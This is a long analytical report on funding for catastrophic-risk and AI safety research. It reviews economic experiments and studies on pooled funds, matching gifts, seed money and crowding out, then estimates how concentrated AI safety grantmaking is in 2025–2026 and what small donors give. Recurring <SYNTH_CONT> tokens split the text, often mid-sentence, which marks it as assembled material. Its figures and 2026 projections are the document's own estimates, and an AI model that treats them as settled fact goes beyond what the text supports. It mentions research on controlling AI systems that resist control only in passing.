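The percentages depend on the rules of the game. In an earlier experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, groups with one project reached the threshold in at most 31% of rounds. Corazzini and colleagues suggest that their groups did better because the bonus was large. Losing every token is also harsher than what most donors face, since a charity that misses its target can usually spend the money on something and crowdfunding sites return it. Corazzini and colleagues expected refunds to make people more persistent but not to remove the problem.

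A long list of charities does not put donors off by itself. In a study by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, people who could either keep one euro or give it to a charity on a list were no less generous when the list was longer. One euro does not decide whether a large charity survives, so participants did not have to guess what others would give.

### Giving through an intermediary

In *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019) tested whether giving through an intermediary, as donors to a pooled fund do, prevents such failures. They ran the experiment at Bocconi University in Milan and assigned 72 people to each version, again in groups of four over twelve rounds, with the same tokens and threshold. Each group faced twelve accounts, four with a bonus of 30 points and eight with a bonus of 20, and the computer chose a new set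 of higher-bonus accounts every four rounds. Participants earned an average of €14.50 for an hour.

In two versions, the computer picked one member at random in each round to act as intermediary. The other three could send this person any number of their tokens before everyone decided how to allocate the tokens they held. In one version the intermediary could keep the tokens they received, and in the other they had to put all of them into collective accounts of their choice.

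Groups reached a threshold in 39.4% of rounds with no intermediary, 66.2% when an intermediary had to pass the tokens on, and 29.6% when the intermediary could keep them. The last rate is not reliably different from the first, but people gave less when the intermediary could keep the tokens, at 16.7 tokens each per round compared with 24.5 with no intermediary.

The intermediary who had to pass tokens on helped mainly by concentrating them. People in that version gave 30 tokens a round, not reliably more than the 24.5 given without an intermediary. The benefit was greatest in the first round and in the two later rounds when the better accounts changed. Without an intermediary, only one group in 18 succeeded in any of those three rounds. With an intermediary who had to pass tokens on, between half and two thirds did. This suggests that a pooled fund is most useful to donors when good projects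 are new or change quickly, and less useful when everyone already knows where the others give.

Trust affected how much people sent. Under the rule, the three members together sent the intermediary about 85 tokens a round. Without it, they sent 76 in the first round and 21 in the last.

Real pooled funds fall somewhere between the two versions. The law stops managers from pocketing gifts, but they may spend them on a larger staff or on projects that the donors would not have chosen. Corazzini and colleagues meant the unrestricted version to cover these cases too. Their result is a reason to prefer funds with a clear remit and a limit on overheads. But it probably exaggerates the danger of giving managers discretion, because a new intermediary took over at random each round and none could earn a reputation, as a real fund can by publishing its grants.

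The screen also showed what each account would pay, so the intermediary needed no special knowledge. The experiment therefore did not test whether fund managers judge projects better than donors do. It more closely resembles a donor lottery, where chance also decides who directs the money.

### Following the richest member

Members of these groups all had the same income and ranked the accounts in the same order. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) let both differ between members in *Coordinated selection of collective action*. In February 2021 they ran the experiment online with 240 people recruited through the University of Venice, 60 in each of four versions. Participants earned €14.42 on average for about 90 minutes.

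Where incomes differed, the four members of a group received 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens a round instead of 55 each. Where tastes differed, each member had a different favourite among the four good accounts. The favourite paid that member a bonus of 39 points, while the other three paid 27. Everyone knew everyone else's income and favourite.

Groups whose members had equal incomes and the same tastes reached a threshold in 50% of rounds. When only tastes differed, the figure fell to 34.4%, because members disagreed about where to give. When incomes differed as well, it rose to 56.7%. In about 96% of these successful rounds, the group funded the richest member's favourite.

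The pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen the richest member give. The other three members together put 42 tokens into the richest member's favourite and at most 23 into any other member's. Nobody could lobby or advertise, so each must have expected the others to give to the richest member's favourite. Groups then stayed with the account that had worked. Across all four versions of the experiment, 49 of the 60 groups funded only one account throughout, and only two switched.

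The richest members had more influence, but they also gave more. In the more successful groups with both differences, the richest gave an average of 62 of their 76 tokens, and the poorest gave 24 of their 34. Members of these groups ended up with similar earnings despite their unequal incomes.

Corazzini and colleagues apply this result to philanthropy, where smaller funders may watch what the Gates Foundation supports before they commit money. If small donors to catastrophic-risk research follow a main donor in the same way, the projects that donor favours will reach their minimum budgets more easily, while projects that appeal mostly to small donors will struggle to reach theirs. The main donor will also influence more money than it gives. Nobody in the experiment lost by following, but groups supported a narrower range of projects. This narrowing would do more harm in a field where people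 disagree about which risks matter most.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the richest member, with 35% of the group's tokens, could not reach the threshold without the others' gifts, whereas a main donor can often pay for a whole project. If the main donor would do so anyway, small donors who follow it mostly free up its money for something else.

### Matching and seed money

Researchers have also tested fundraising methods by randomly assigning real donors to receive different letters. Because the assignment is random, any difference in giving too large to be due to chance must come from the letters.

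*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment in which about 50,000 past donors to a politically active American charity received fundraising letters. Some letters made an ordinary appeal, while others offered a match from another donor of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. The offer of a match made people 22% more likely to give and raised the amount given per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. Higher match ratios did no better than one to one.

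A donor who cared only about how much the charity received should have found a three-to-one match far more attractive than a one-to-one match, because getting the charity $100 costs the donor $25 under the first and $50 under the second. Since the ratio made no difference, the offer probably worked as a prompt to give now or as a sign that someone with money trusted the charity.

With a 19% gain, an appeal that would have raised $10,000 without a match raises $11,900. If the matching donor would have given the same money to the charity anyway, the match adds $1,900. A funder in this field that turns part of a grant into a matching pledge could hope for a similar gain, but not for donations to double.

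Seed money is a large gift that a charity announces before it asks others to give. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) describes an experiment in which 3,000 households in Florida received letters asking for money to buy computers for a university research centre. Each computer cost $3,000, and households were told that the university had already secured 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. Those told 67% gave nearly six times as much in total as those told 10%. A promise to return the money if the appeal missed its target raised gifts by about 20%.

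This is strong evidence against the idea that a large early gift drives small donors away, at least when a clear sum remains to be raised. It is unclear why they gave more. They may have thought their gifts were more likely to complete the purchase, or taken the university's own commitment as a sign that the project was sound. The trial raised money for campus computers, and a sixfold rise from a low base in one mailing does not predict how donors would respond to a research institute.

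Later trials cast more doubt on matching than on lead gifts. Huck and Rasul (2011), in *Matched fundraising*, wrote to 14,000 regular visitors to the Bavarian State Opera about a charitable project. Some learned only that a donor had already given a large sum, while others learned that the donor would match their gifts. Matching brought in more when the match was counted in the total, but people offered a match gave less of their own money than those told only about the lead gift. Huck and Rasul concluded that a charity free to use the lead gift as it likes should announce it rather than use it for matching. Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and challenge gifts to charity*, found that an unconditional lead gift increased donations but a match did not.

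The gain from a match may not last. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, followed students at the University of Zurich after a matching offer ended. More students gave during the offer, but fewer gave afterwards, and the effect over the whole period was negative.

Trials of this kind record gifts to one organisation and usually miss any effect on gifts to others. Corazzini and colleagues describe a study by Cairns and Slonim of collections during Catholic Masses, in which people gave less to the first collection when they knew a second was coming. A successful appeal by one catastrophic-risk organisation could likewise take money from another that the same people support.

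### Grants and gifts in charities' accounts

Accounts cover thousands of charities over many years, but charities don't receive grants at random. After a hurricane, a relief charity receives more from government and more from the public. Someone who compared its accounts from year to year might conclude that grants attract gifts, even though the hurricane caused both.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used the American tax returns of 8,062 charities from 1985 to 2002. The charities provided housing, food, employment help and other social services. On average, each received $905,000 a year in government grants and $787,000 in private gifts, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

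They first compared each charity with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between charities such as size or reputation. In this comparison, an extra dollar of grants was associated with 2.5 cents more in private gifts. They then used an instrument, which is something that changes grants without directly changing what donors want to give. Their instrument was the seniority of each state's members of Congress, who influence where federal money goes. If private giving falls when politics alone has raised the grants, the grants are the likely cause.

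The result reversed. Each extra dollar of grants reduced private gifts by about 76 cents.

Andreoni and Payne then asked how much of this fall in giving came from donors and how much from the charities, which often see fundraising as an unpleasant necessity. They estimated that a charity spent 14 cents less on fundraising for each dollar of grants, and that each dollar of fundraising brought in $5.64. The cut in fundraising therefore reduced gifts by 0.141 × $5.644, or about 80 cents. This is slightly more than the total fall of 76 cents, which implies that donors would have given about 4 cents more if charities had asked as often as before.

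After a $1,000 grant, the charity lost $757 in gifts but spent $141 less on fundraising, so it ended up about $385 better off.

These figures are rough. The margin of error on the 76 cents runs from about 18 cents to $1.34. Politicians' seniority had a fairly weak effect on grants, and surprisingly, more senior representation went with smaller grants. When Andreoni and Payne left out crime and legal charities, the estimate fell to 55 cents, and when they added environmental ones, it rose to $1.26. Their conclusions about fundraising were similar in most of these variations, which makes that part of the finding more convincing than any single percentage.

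Andreoni and Payne's second study, *Crowding Oot* (2013), used better data, from the returns of about 12,000 Canadian social welfare and community charities over up to 15 years. The charities were small, with average private income of $49,000 a year. Canadian returns list separately gifts from individuals, income from events such as galas, and money from other charities, most of it from foundations. The instruments were again political, based on how long each province's members of the federal parliament had served and which party they belonged to.

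A dollar of government money reduced a charity's private income by 83 to 98 cents. Gifts from individuals fell by 19 to 36 cents, which Andreoni and Payne attributed entirely to weaker fundraising. They calculated that individuals would otherwise have given 24 to 41 cents more. Their explanation is that individuals know little about a charity and treat a government grant as a sign of quality. Foundations know more and need such a sign less, and money from foundations and other charities fell by 17 to 30 cents.

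It is uncertain how much of the fall in individual gifts came from donors' own choices and how much from reduced fundraising. Andreoni and Payne tried four sets of instruments, which gave estimates of the fall in fundraising from 2 to 22 cents per dollar of grants, and they used the most precise estimate, 22 cents. If fundraising fell by only 2 cents, that would explain about 5 cents of the fall in individual gifts, since a dollar of fundraising brings in about $2.73 from individuals. Individuals would then have cut their gifts by around 14 cents by choice. The claim that a grant attracts individuals therefore depends heavily on which estimate is used. Charities also did not report how much fundraising they aimed at each kind of donor, so Andreoni and Payne had to assume that the last dollar spent on each brought in the same amount.

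Some of the lost income can stay in the charitable sector, because foundations can give their share of it to other charities. Andreoni and Payne calculated that this share is about a third.

Foundation grants may have a different effect from government grants. In *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving?*, Khovrenkov (2019) matched Canadian social welfare and community charities to the foundations that supported them, and estimated that an extra dollar from a foundation brings in three dollars from private donors. The argument is that foundations learn about charities by reviewing their applications, and individuals who lack the time to do this treat a grant as a recommendation.

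Kryvoruchko (2012) describes the method in a draft with the same title, which covers 3,933 charities from 1997 to 2007. The study compares each charity with itself over time and adjusts for changes in the surrounding neighbourhood. In a simple version of the calculation, the estimated gain is $3.40 to $4.40 per foundation dollar. It falls to $2 when the study uses figures from the foundations' own records as instruments, to separate the effect of a grant from whatever already made the charity attractive.

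A thesis chapter on the same question, in *Three Essays in Public Economics*, estimates $3.70. Because the estimate moves between $2 and $3.70 as the analysis changes, it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size reliably. The instruments are valid only if foundations' circumstances affect gifts solely through the grants. A regional boom that enriched both foundations and individual donors could violate that condition. Some foundation grants also require the charity to raise money from others, so a rise in private giving need not mean that donors took the grant as a recommendation. The draft opens with such a case, in which grant incentives from the Gates Foundation encouraged Rotary International to raise over $170 million for polio eradication.

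### Comparing the laboratory, the letters and the accounts

Laboratory studies and American accounts give similar figures for crowding out, but they measure different things. In an experiment Andreoni published in 1993, participants who were taxed towards a public good cut their voluntary gifts by about 71 cents per dollar of tax. Nobody raises funds in such an experiment, so the whole reduction comes from the givers, who can see what the tax has paid for. In the American accounts, the 76-cent reduction comes almost entirely from charities doing less fundraising. Real donors may not learn of a grant until the charity's tax return appears, if at all.

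*Government Support and Charitable Donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) is a meta-analysis of the earlier research. About two thirds of its estimates showed private gifts falling as government support rose, and one third showed them rising. In experiments, an extra dollar of support reduced gifts by 64 cents on average, while in non-experimental data it increased them by 6 cents. The difference fits the idea that people react more when they know about the grant. Part of the difference may also come from studies that did not deal with the hurricane problem, since the same American accounts showed a small increase in gifts before Andreoni and Payne used instruments and a large fall afterwards.

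In the trials of fundraising letters, news of a lead gift usually brought in more money, while in the accounts, charities that received large grants raised less. Both findings can be true because a researcher running a trial sends the same number of letters whether or not there is a lead gift, but a charity that has just received a large grant can stop sending them. The grant may make each letter more effective and still reduce the total raised because the charity sends fewer letters.

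This makes the weeks after a large grant a poor time for a catastrophic-risk research organisation to stop asking for donations. A main donor that wanted its grantees to keep their small donors could also make continued fundraising a condition of the grant. Andreoni and Payne suggest a similar rule for government grants, which would require a charity to raise some private money in return. The rule would work only if the charity's own behaviour, rather than its donors', causes most of the loss of donations.

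The percentages do not transfer well to institutes with one dominant donor. An institute that receives $1 million from a main donor and $50,000 from small donors cannot lose 76 cents in small gifts for each dollar of the grant, because that would come to $760,000. It could still lose most of the $50,000, which would have little effect on this year's budget but would matter much more if the main donor left.

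The evidence on funging is thinner. Most of the studies measure how other people respond to a large gift or grant, not how a large donor responds to many small ones. The closest evidence comes from the Canadian foundations, which gave less to charities that had other money. In Andreoni and Payne's main calculation, only 1 to 14 cents of the reduction per dollar of grants was a direct response, and the rest resulted from weaker fundraising. The direct response was larger if fundraising fell less than they assumed. Those foundations were also responding to government money, and a foundation that supports a food bank does not necessarily study its whole budget. A main donor that reviews an institute's accounts every year and calculates its remaining need is better placed to respond, and could offset much more than 14 cents of each dollar.

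## Grant records: how concentrated the money is

A main donor can offset other people's gifts across a field only if it provides a large share of that field's funding. Grant lists give a fairly good estimate of one donor's share of funding in AI safety and a much rougher one in biosecurity. They show who gave money to whom, but not what a funder would have done if others had given more or less. They also miss most gifts that individuals make directly to organisations.

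### Coefficient Giving's growth

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million by September 2026.

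Coefficient Giving warned in its March 2026 annual letter that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time starting organisations that could absorb more money later.

Most other funders did not keep pace with Coefficient Giving in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors fund publicly posted projects, tracks the main grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants fell from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, and the Long-Term Future Fund's fell from $5–6 million to $1.2 million. Longview more than doubled its giving to AI safety, to over $60 million. Together the three gave at most about $77 million in 2024 and about $96 million in 2025, a rise of about a quarter. Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled, so the money almost certainly became more concentrated in 2025.

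### Shares of the field in 2025 and 2026

The amounts below come from Manifund's November 2026 edition, in millions of dollars. The shares are simple divisions by the column totals.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Good Ventures | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
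| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to rich donors, with its own funds | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish body that pools money from over a dozen donors | blank | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
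| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several funders | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent projects | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant programme of the German investor Jan Beckers | blank | – | 10 | 0.5% |
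| Manifund | Website for public project proposals | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%. The largest funder's share does not depend on how the others divide the rest, so economists also use the Herfindahl index, the sum of every funder's squared share. The index is 1 if one funder gives everything and 0.1 (10 × 0.1²) if ten funders give equal amounts.

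For 2025, Coefficient Giving contributes 0.722², or 0.52, to the index. Longview adds 0.106², or 0.01, and the other six funders together add just under 0.01, so the index is 0.54. For 2026, Coefficient Giving contributes 0.540², or 0.29, the OpenAI Foundation 0.02, Longview 0.01 and the remaining ten funders together 0.01, so the index is 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. AI safety had the equivalent of about 1.8 equal funders in 2025 and should have 3.0 in 2026.

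### How much the gaps in the table matter

Several of the amounts are guesses, and some money appears twice. The next table repeats the calculation with one change at a time.

| Year | Change | Coefficient's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | 72% | 0.54 |
| 2025 | Astralis gave $30 million | 69% | 0.49 |
| 2025 | Coefficient gave $351 million, not $409 million | 69% | 0.50 |
| 2026 | None | 54% | 0.33 |
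| 2026 | Moskovitz's gifts through others count with Coefficient's | 56% | 0.35 |
| 2026 | OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 62% | 0.42 |
| 2026 | The next four funders give half what they plan | 65% | 0.45 |

The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, but the foundation raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of that probably belongs in 2025. Manifund's total of $409 million for Coefficient Giving combines the public grants of two of its funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more widely. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million has a narrower scope and is a better match for the billion-dollar figure for 2026.

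The 2026 column consists mostly of plans. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, so its $250 million is an estimate. Macroscopic's target is "up to" $100 million and also covers animal welfare. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring material that it has since taken down. In July the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had estimated far more for Longview. It took the growth in a running total on Longview's website over half a year, from $89 million to $266 million, and doubled it.

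Some of the money in other funders' rows also comes from Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round, Moskovitz supplied $29 million and Tallinn $34 million. Tallinn's share was about the same as in 2025, so the fund's growth came entirely from Moskovitz, who already dominated the field. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If these gifts come on top of Coefficient Giving's billion, the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune supplies about 56% of the 2026 total.

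Coefficient Giving also influences money that is not in its row. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026, and more from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises.

Unpublished grants bias the estimate in the same direction. By mid-October, the two public lists of Coefficient Giving's grants showed $287 million for 2026, less than it had committed in August alone. One reader of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) thought its public database might be missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. Manifund has since started a broader database, Trace. It listed $2.8 billion in AI safety grants at launch, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by November. The increase includes new giving as well as older grants and estimates that Manifund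 added.

Coefficient Giving counts all of a three-year grant in the year it commits the money, so the 2026 total includes money that organisations will receive in 2027 and 2028.

Most of these corrections, applied one at a time, still leave funding clearly less concentrated in 2026 than in 2025, but combining the least favourable ones does not. With the narrower Coefficient Giving figure and $30 million from Astralis, the 2025 share is 65%. If the next four funders give half of what they plan and Moskovitz's other gifts are counted with Coefficient Giving's, the 2026 share is 68%. Whether concentration fell therefore depends on those four funders carrying out their plans.

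A separate count supports the high figure for 2025. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that organisations in the effective giving movement moved about $2 billion that year, some 30% of it (about $600 million) to catastrophic risks of every kind. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion, half of it to these risks, so it supplied about 83% of the catastrophic-risk money. Moore's count omits Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and adding Manifund's figures for both lowers the share to about 78%. The percentages are rough, and Moore used an AI model to help sort the grants.

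A wider definition of the field gives Coefficient Giving a much lower share. Its article *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy against climate change was $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times the philanthropic money for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI. Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be between 22% and 37% of this. The article gives no breakdown, and it describes Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "currently a concentrated share" of the money. Manifund's list fits that description better, but the share depends on who counts as an AI safety funder.

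### Where the fall comes from

Coefficient Giving's share is falling, even though it added more money in 2026 than any other funder, because the others together plan to give $852 million, up from $157 million in 2025. If they had repeated their 2025 giving, Coefficient Giving's share would have risen to 86% and the index to 0.75.

The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Astralis and Macroscopic account for $560 million of that $695 million rise. Most of them raise money from rich donors or already have large endowments. The bulletin's July edition noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that the growing attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from people new to the cause.

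Small donors have almost no part in this funding. Six of the thirteen funders accept outside donations, but four of them look for larger sums than a small donor can give. Coefficient Giving seeks donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's private funds are open to donors giving at least $100,000. Lightcone Commons asks for donors who see some real chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round. The GTR fund invites co-funders but has no donation page. That leaves small donors with Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund.

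Two public funds, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, gave $7.2 million in 2025, or 1.3% of the total. They expect to give $12 million in 2026, two thirds more, but their share would halve to about 0.65%.

Their money doesn't all come from small donors, either. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund put $2.8 million through Manifund between January and November 2026, about two fifths of what passed through the site. The Transformative AI Fund began with about $0.9 million left over from its predecessor.

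The table omits gifts made directly to organisations, so small donors' true share is larger than 0.65%. Small donors would need to give about $97 million a year to supply 5% of the enlarged total. Lowering Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to 53% would take about $35 million of new money, or $1,000 each from 35,000 people, assuming no funder gives less in response.

Small grantmakers look more important when measured by number of grants rather than dollars. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, averaging about $7,000 each. The larger of Coefficient Giving's two public lists had 75 grants for 2026. Someone who needs $5,000 to run a workshop or try out a research idea deals with a different set of funders from an institute that needs $5 million. Because the index weights every dollar equally, it is a poor guide to how many funders someone seeking a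 small grant can approach.

### The view from the organisations

Three of Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2026 add up to about $298 million, more than any other funder expects to give to the entire field. It committed $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems do what people intend; more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that resist it; and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026.

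Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start, though Resolution hopes to add others once it has results. The Long-Term Future Fund would need more than 130 years to give $160 million at its 2025 rate, and about 30 years at its earlier rate of $5–6 million a year.

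Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the gifts of $70,000 or more that the organisation has received since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, about 96% of the listed total, and all other funders gave $2.2 million. Coefficient Giving's true share of gifts is a little lower, because the list omits smaller gifts and gives no amount for one from Schmidt Sciences. The list also excludes the fees Epoch AI earns from companies and government bodies.

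The latest entry, for October 2026, is $22.7 million, a third of the $68 million. If Coefficient Giving kept giving at that level, other donors would have to give Epoch AI $22.7 million every year for Coefficient Giving to supply only half of its gifts. That would take nearly 23,000 people giving $1,000 each, and a few dozen other organisations compete for the same donors.

Coefficient Giving reported in a 2025 article on the need for more funders that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. When an organisation holds to such a limit, a dollar from another donor can let it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. The outside gift is then effectively matched, so f in the earlier formula is about −1.

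The match is real only if the organisation would otherwise refuse the money and Good Ventures is willing to give it. Muehlhauser gave the same wish for other funders as one reason a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly may still be short of money. A small donor could ask an organisation whether it limits how much it accepts from its main donor, and whether it has reached that limit. For a group that has, adding outside money that lets it accept more from the main donor matters more than replacing part of that donor's money.

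An organisation's funders may give very different amounts. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for it in the 2025 round, about 3% of the total, including a $719,000 pledge to match outside gifts.

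Early gifts can matter more than their share of total funding suggests. In August 2023 four people with regranting budgets on Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) presents this as a success of its programme, but Manifund was appealing for donations and chose a case that had turned out well. Other funders might also have backed Timaeus a few months later. Still, the example shows how a small sum can affect the field by arriving when a group has no other money, an effect that a table of annual totals cannot capture.

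### Biosecurity and other risks

Manifund's table covers only AI safety. Records for other risks are thinner, and the funders differ. The Survival and Flourishing Fund once spread its grants more widely but now gives mainly to AI work. Of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025, about $29 million was for AI groups and about $2.6 million for biosecurity groups, when recipients are sorted by their main work. SecureBio and its SecureDNA project together received $2.25 million of the biosecurity money.

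Other global catastrophic risks received between $30,000 and $290,000, depending on how one classifies groups that do several kinds of work. The lower figure is a single grant to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The remaining $2 million or so went to various causes, including forecasting and longevity.

These amounts overstate what organisations were sure to receive, because the fund recommended $9.7 million of the $34.3 million (28%) as matching pledges. If no outside donor had given, the round would have paid out about $25 million.

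In biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's $65 million in 2025 was about 25 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $2.6 million. Sentinel Bio, a specialist funder, gave between $5 million and $10 million, by Moore's estimate. Coefficient Giving therefore supplied between 84% and 90% of the three funders' total. Its share of all biosecurity funding would be lower, because governments and large health foundations spend far more on preventing epidemics in general. Still, these figures suggest that a group working on engineered pandemics has fewer large philanthropic funders available than an AI safety group has. Nuclear work depends on a different set of foundations, and some of the largest have left the field.

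### Money from governments and companies

Manifund's totals leave out most public and company money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research on controlling advanced AI. It later raised the total to £27 million and announced the first 60 grants. AI companies and philanthropic funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also contribute. OpenAI announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it was giving $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total.

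Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes an earlier, smaller joint fund of more than $10 million, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several foundations and Jaan Tallinn. The fund had paid out most of its money by the end of 2025, and Manifund found no new grantees in 2026.

In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to train AI models, committed $5 million to safety research. In the United States, the government agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, a programme that offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpreting and controlling AI systems.

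Counting NVIDIA's promise as $50 million a year, all of the Alignment Project's roughly $35 million as 2026 funding, and Mercor's $5 million raises the field's total by about $90 million and lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to about 51%. The true drop is probably smaller, because computing power is worth less than cash to a group that needs to pay salaries, and some of the Alignment Project's money already appears in other rows.

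Epoch AI accepts paid work from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. This makes it less dependent on Coefficient Giving but gives it the same conflict of interest as any evaluator paid by AI companies. It insists on editorial control over anything it publishes.

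## Surveys, pledges and appeals: what small donors give

Nobody publishes a total for direct individual donations to catastrophic-risk research organisations. The closest substitutes are a survey of the effective altruism movement and the donations that members of Giving What We Can record. Estimating catastrophic-risk giving from either takes some guessing.

### The Effective Altruism Survey

The Effective Altruism Survey is a voluntary survey of people in the movement. Respondents to the 2019 round reported giving $16.1 million the previous year, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that analyses the results. The median gift was $684 and the median share of income given was 3.2%, though a fifth of respondents gave at least a tenth of their income.

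In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 1.3% of donors gave 57% of the money donated. These donors gave about a hundred times as much on average as the others.

The 2020 round was the last to ask how much people had given. The survey's nearest category to catastrophic risk is charities working on the long-term future or AI. Rethink Priorities found that 18% of those who answered had given to one of these, while 62% had given to a global poverty charity. Respondents reported giving $418,000 to long-term and AI charities, $1.7 million to global poverty, $645,000 to animal charities and $331,000 to building the movement. Long-term and AI charities received 13.5% of the $3.1 million reported for these four causes.

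The totals depend heavily on who fills in the survey. Without the top 1.3% of donors, the 2019 round would have recorded $6.9 million instead of $16.1 million, so giving can appear to fall by millions when a few rich donors skip a year. The 2020 breakdown by cause covers $3.1 million, only a fifth of the previous round's total, probably because many donors did not say which causes they supported.

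Donation figures leave out money that people are saving to give later. About a quarter of those who answered a 2020 question about this were doing so, and the amounts they reported had a median of $5,000 and a mean of $134,000. The survey also misses people who support catastrophic-risk organisations but have no connection with effective altruism. Its donation amounts predate ChatGPT, which brought AI risk to a much wider public. The 2024 survey had about 2,000 respondents but did not include a question about how much they gave.

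### The records of Giving What We Can

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record more than $80 million in gifts each year, or about $4,000 each, nearly six times the survey's median. The average includes many people who have pledged a tenth of their income for life, as well as some very large givers. People who give between $10,000 and $100,000 contribute the most in total, according to *GWWC’s 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, and several donors now give $1 million or more, at least 250 times the average.

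These records are also incomplete, because some members give without recording it. Others give less as the years pass. Giving What We Can previously found that pledgers' average donations held steady or grew over time, but its newer analysis found that they fell.

If members divide their money between causes as survey respondents did in 2020, about $11 million of the $80 million goes to catastrophic risks. If the share has since risen to 30%, Moore's estimate for the whole effective giving movement in 2025, the figure is $24 million. Both figures overstate small donors' giving by including million-dollar donors, and understate it by leaving out people who have never used Giving What We Can. The $11–24 million range is 2–4% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025.

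### Two organisations that asked the public

Appeals give a clearer view, because an organisation states how much it needs and then reports how much it received. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did technical research on AI until about 2022 and now mainly warns the public about the race to build superintelligent AI. Lightcone Infrastructure mainly supports other people's research. It runs LessWrong, a website where AI safety researchers publish and argue, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley.

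| Appeal | Goal | Gifts, without the match | Donors | Matching offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, winter 2024–25 | $3 million | over $2.1 million | – | – |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6 million | $1.8 million | about 350 | up to $1.6 million, at $1 per dollar |
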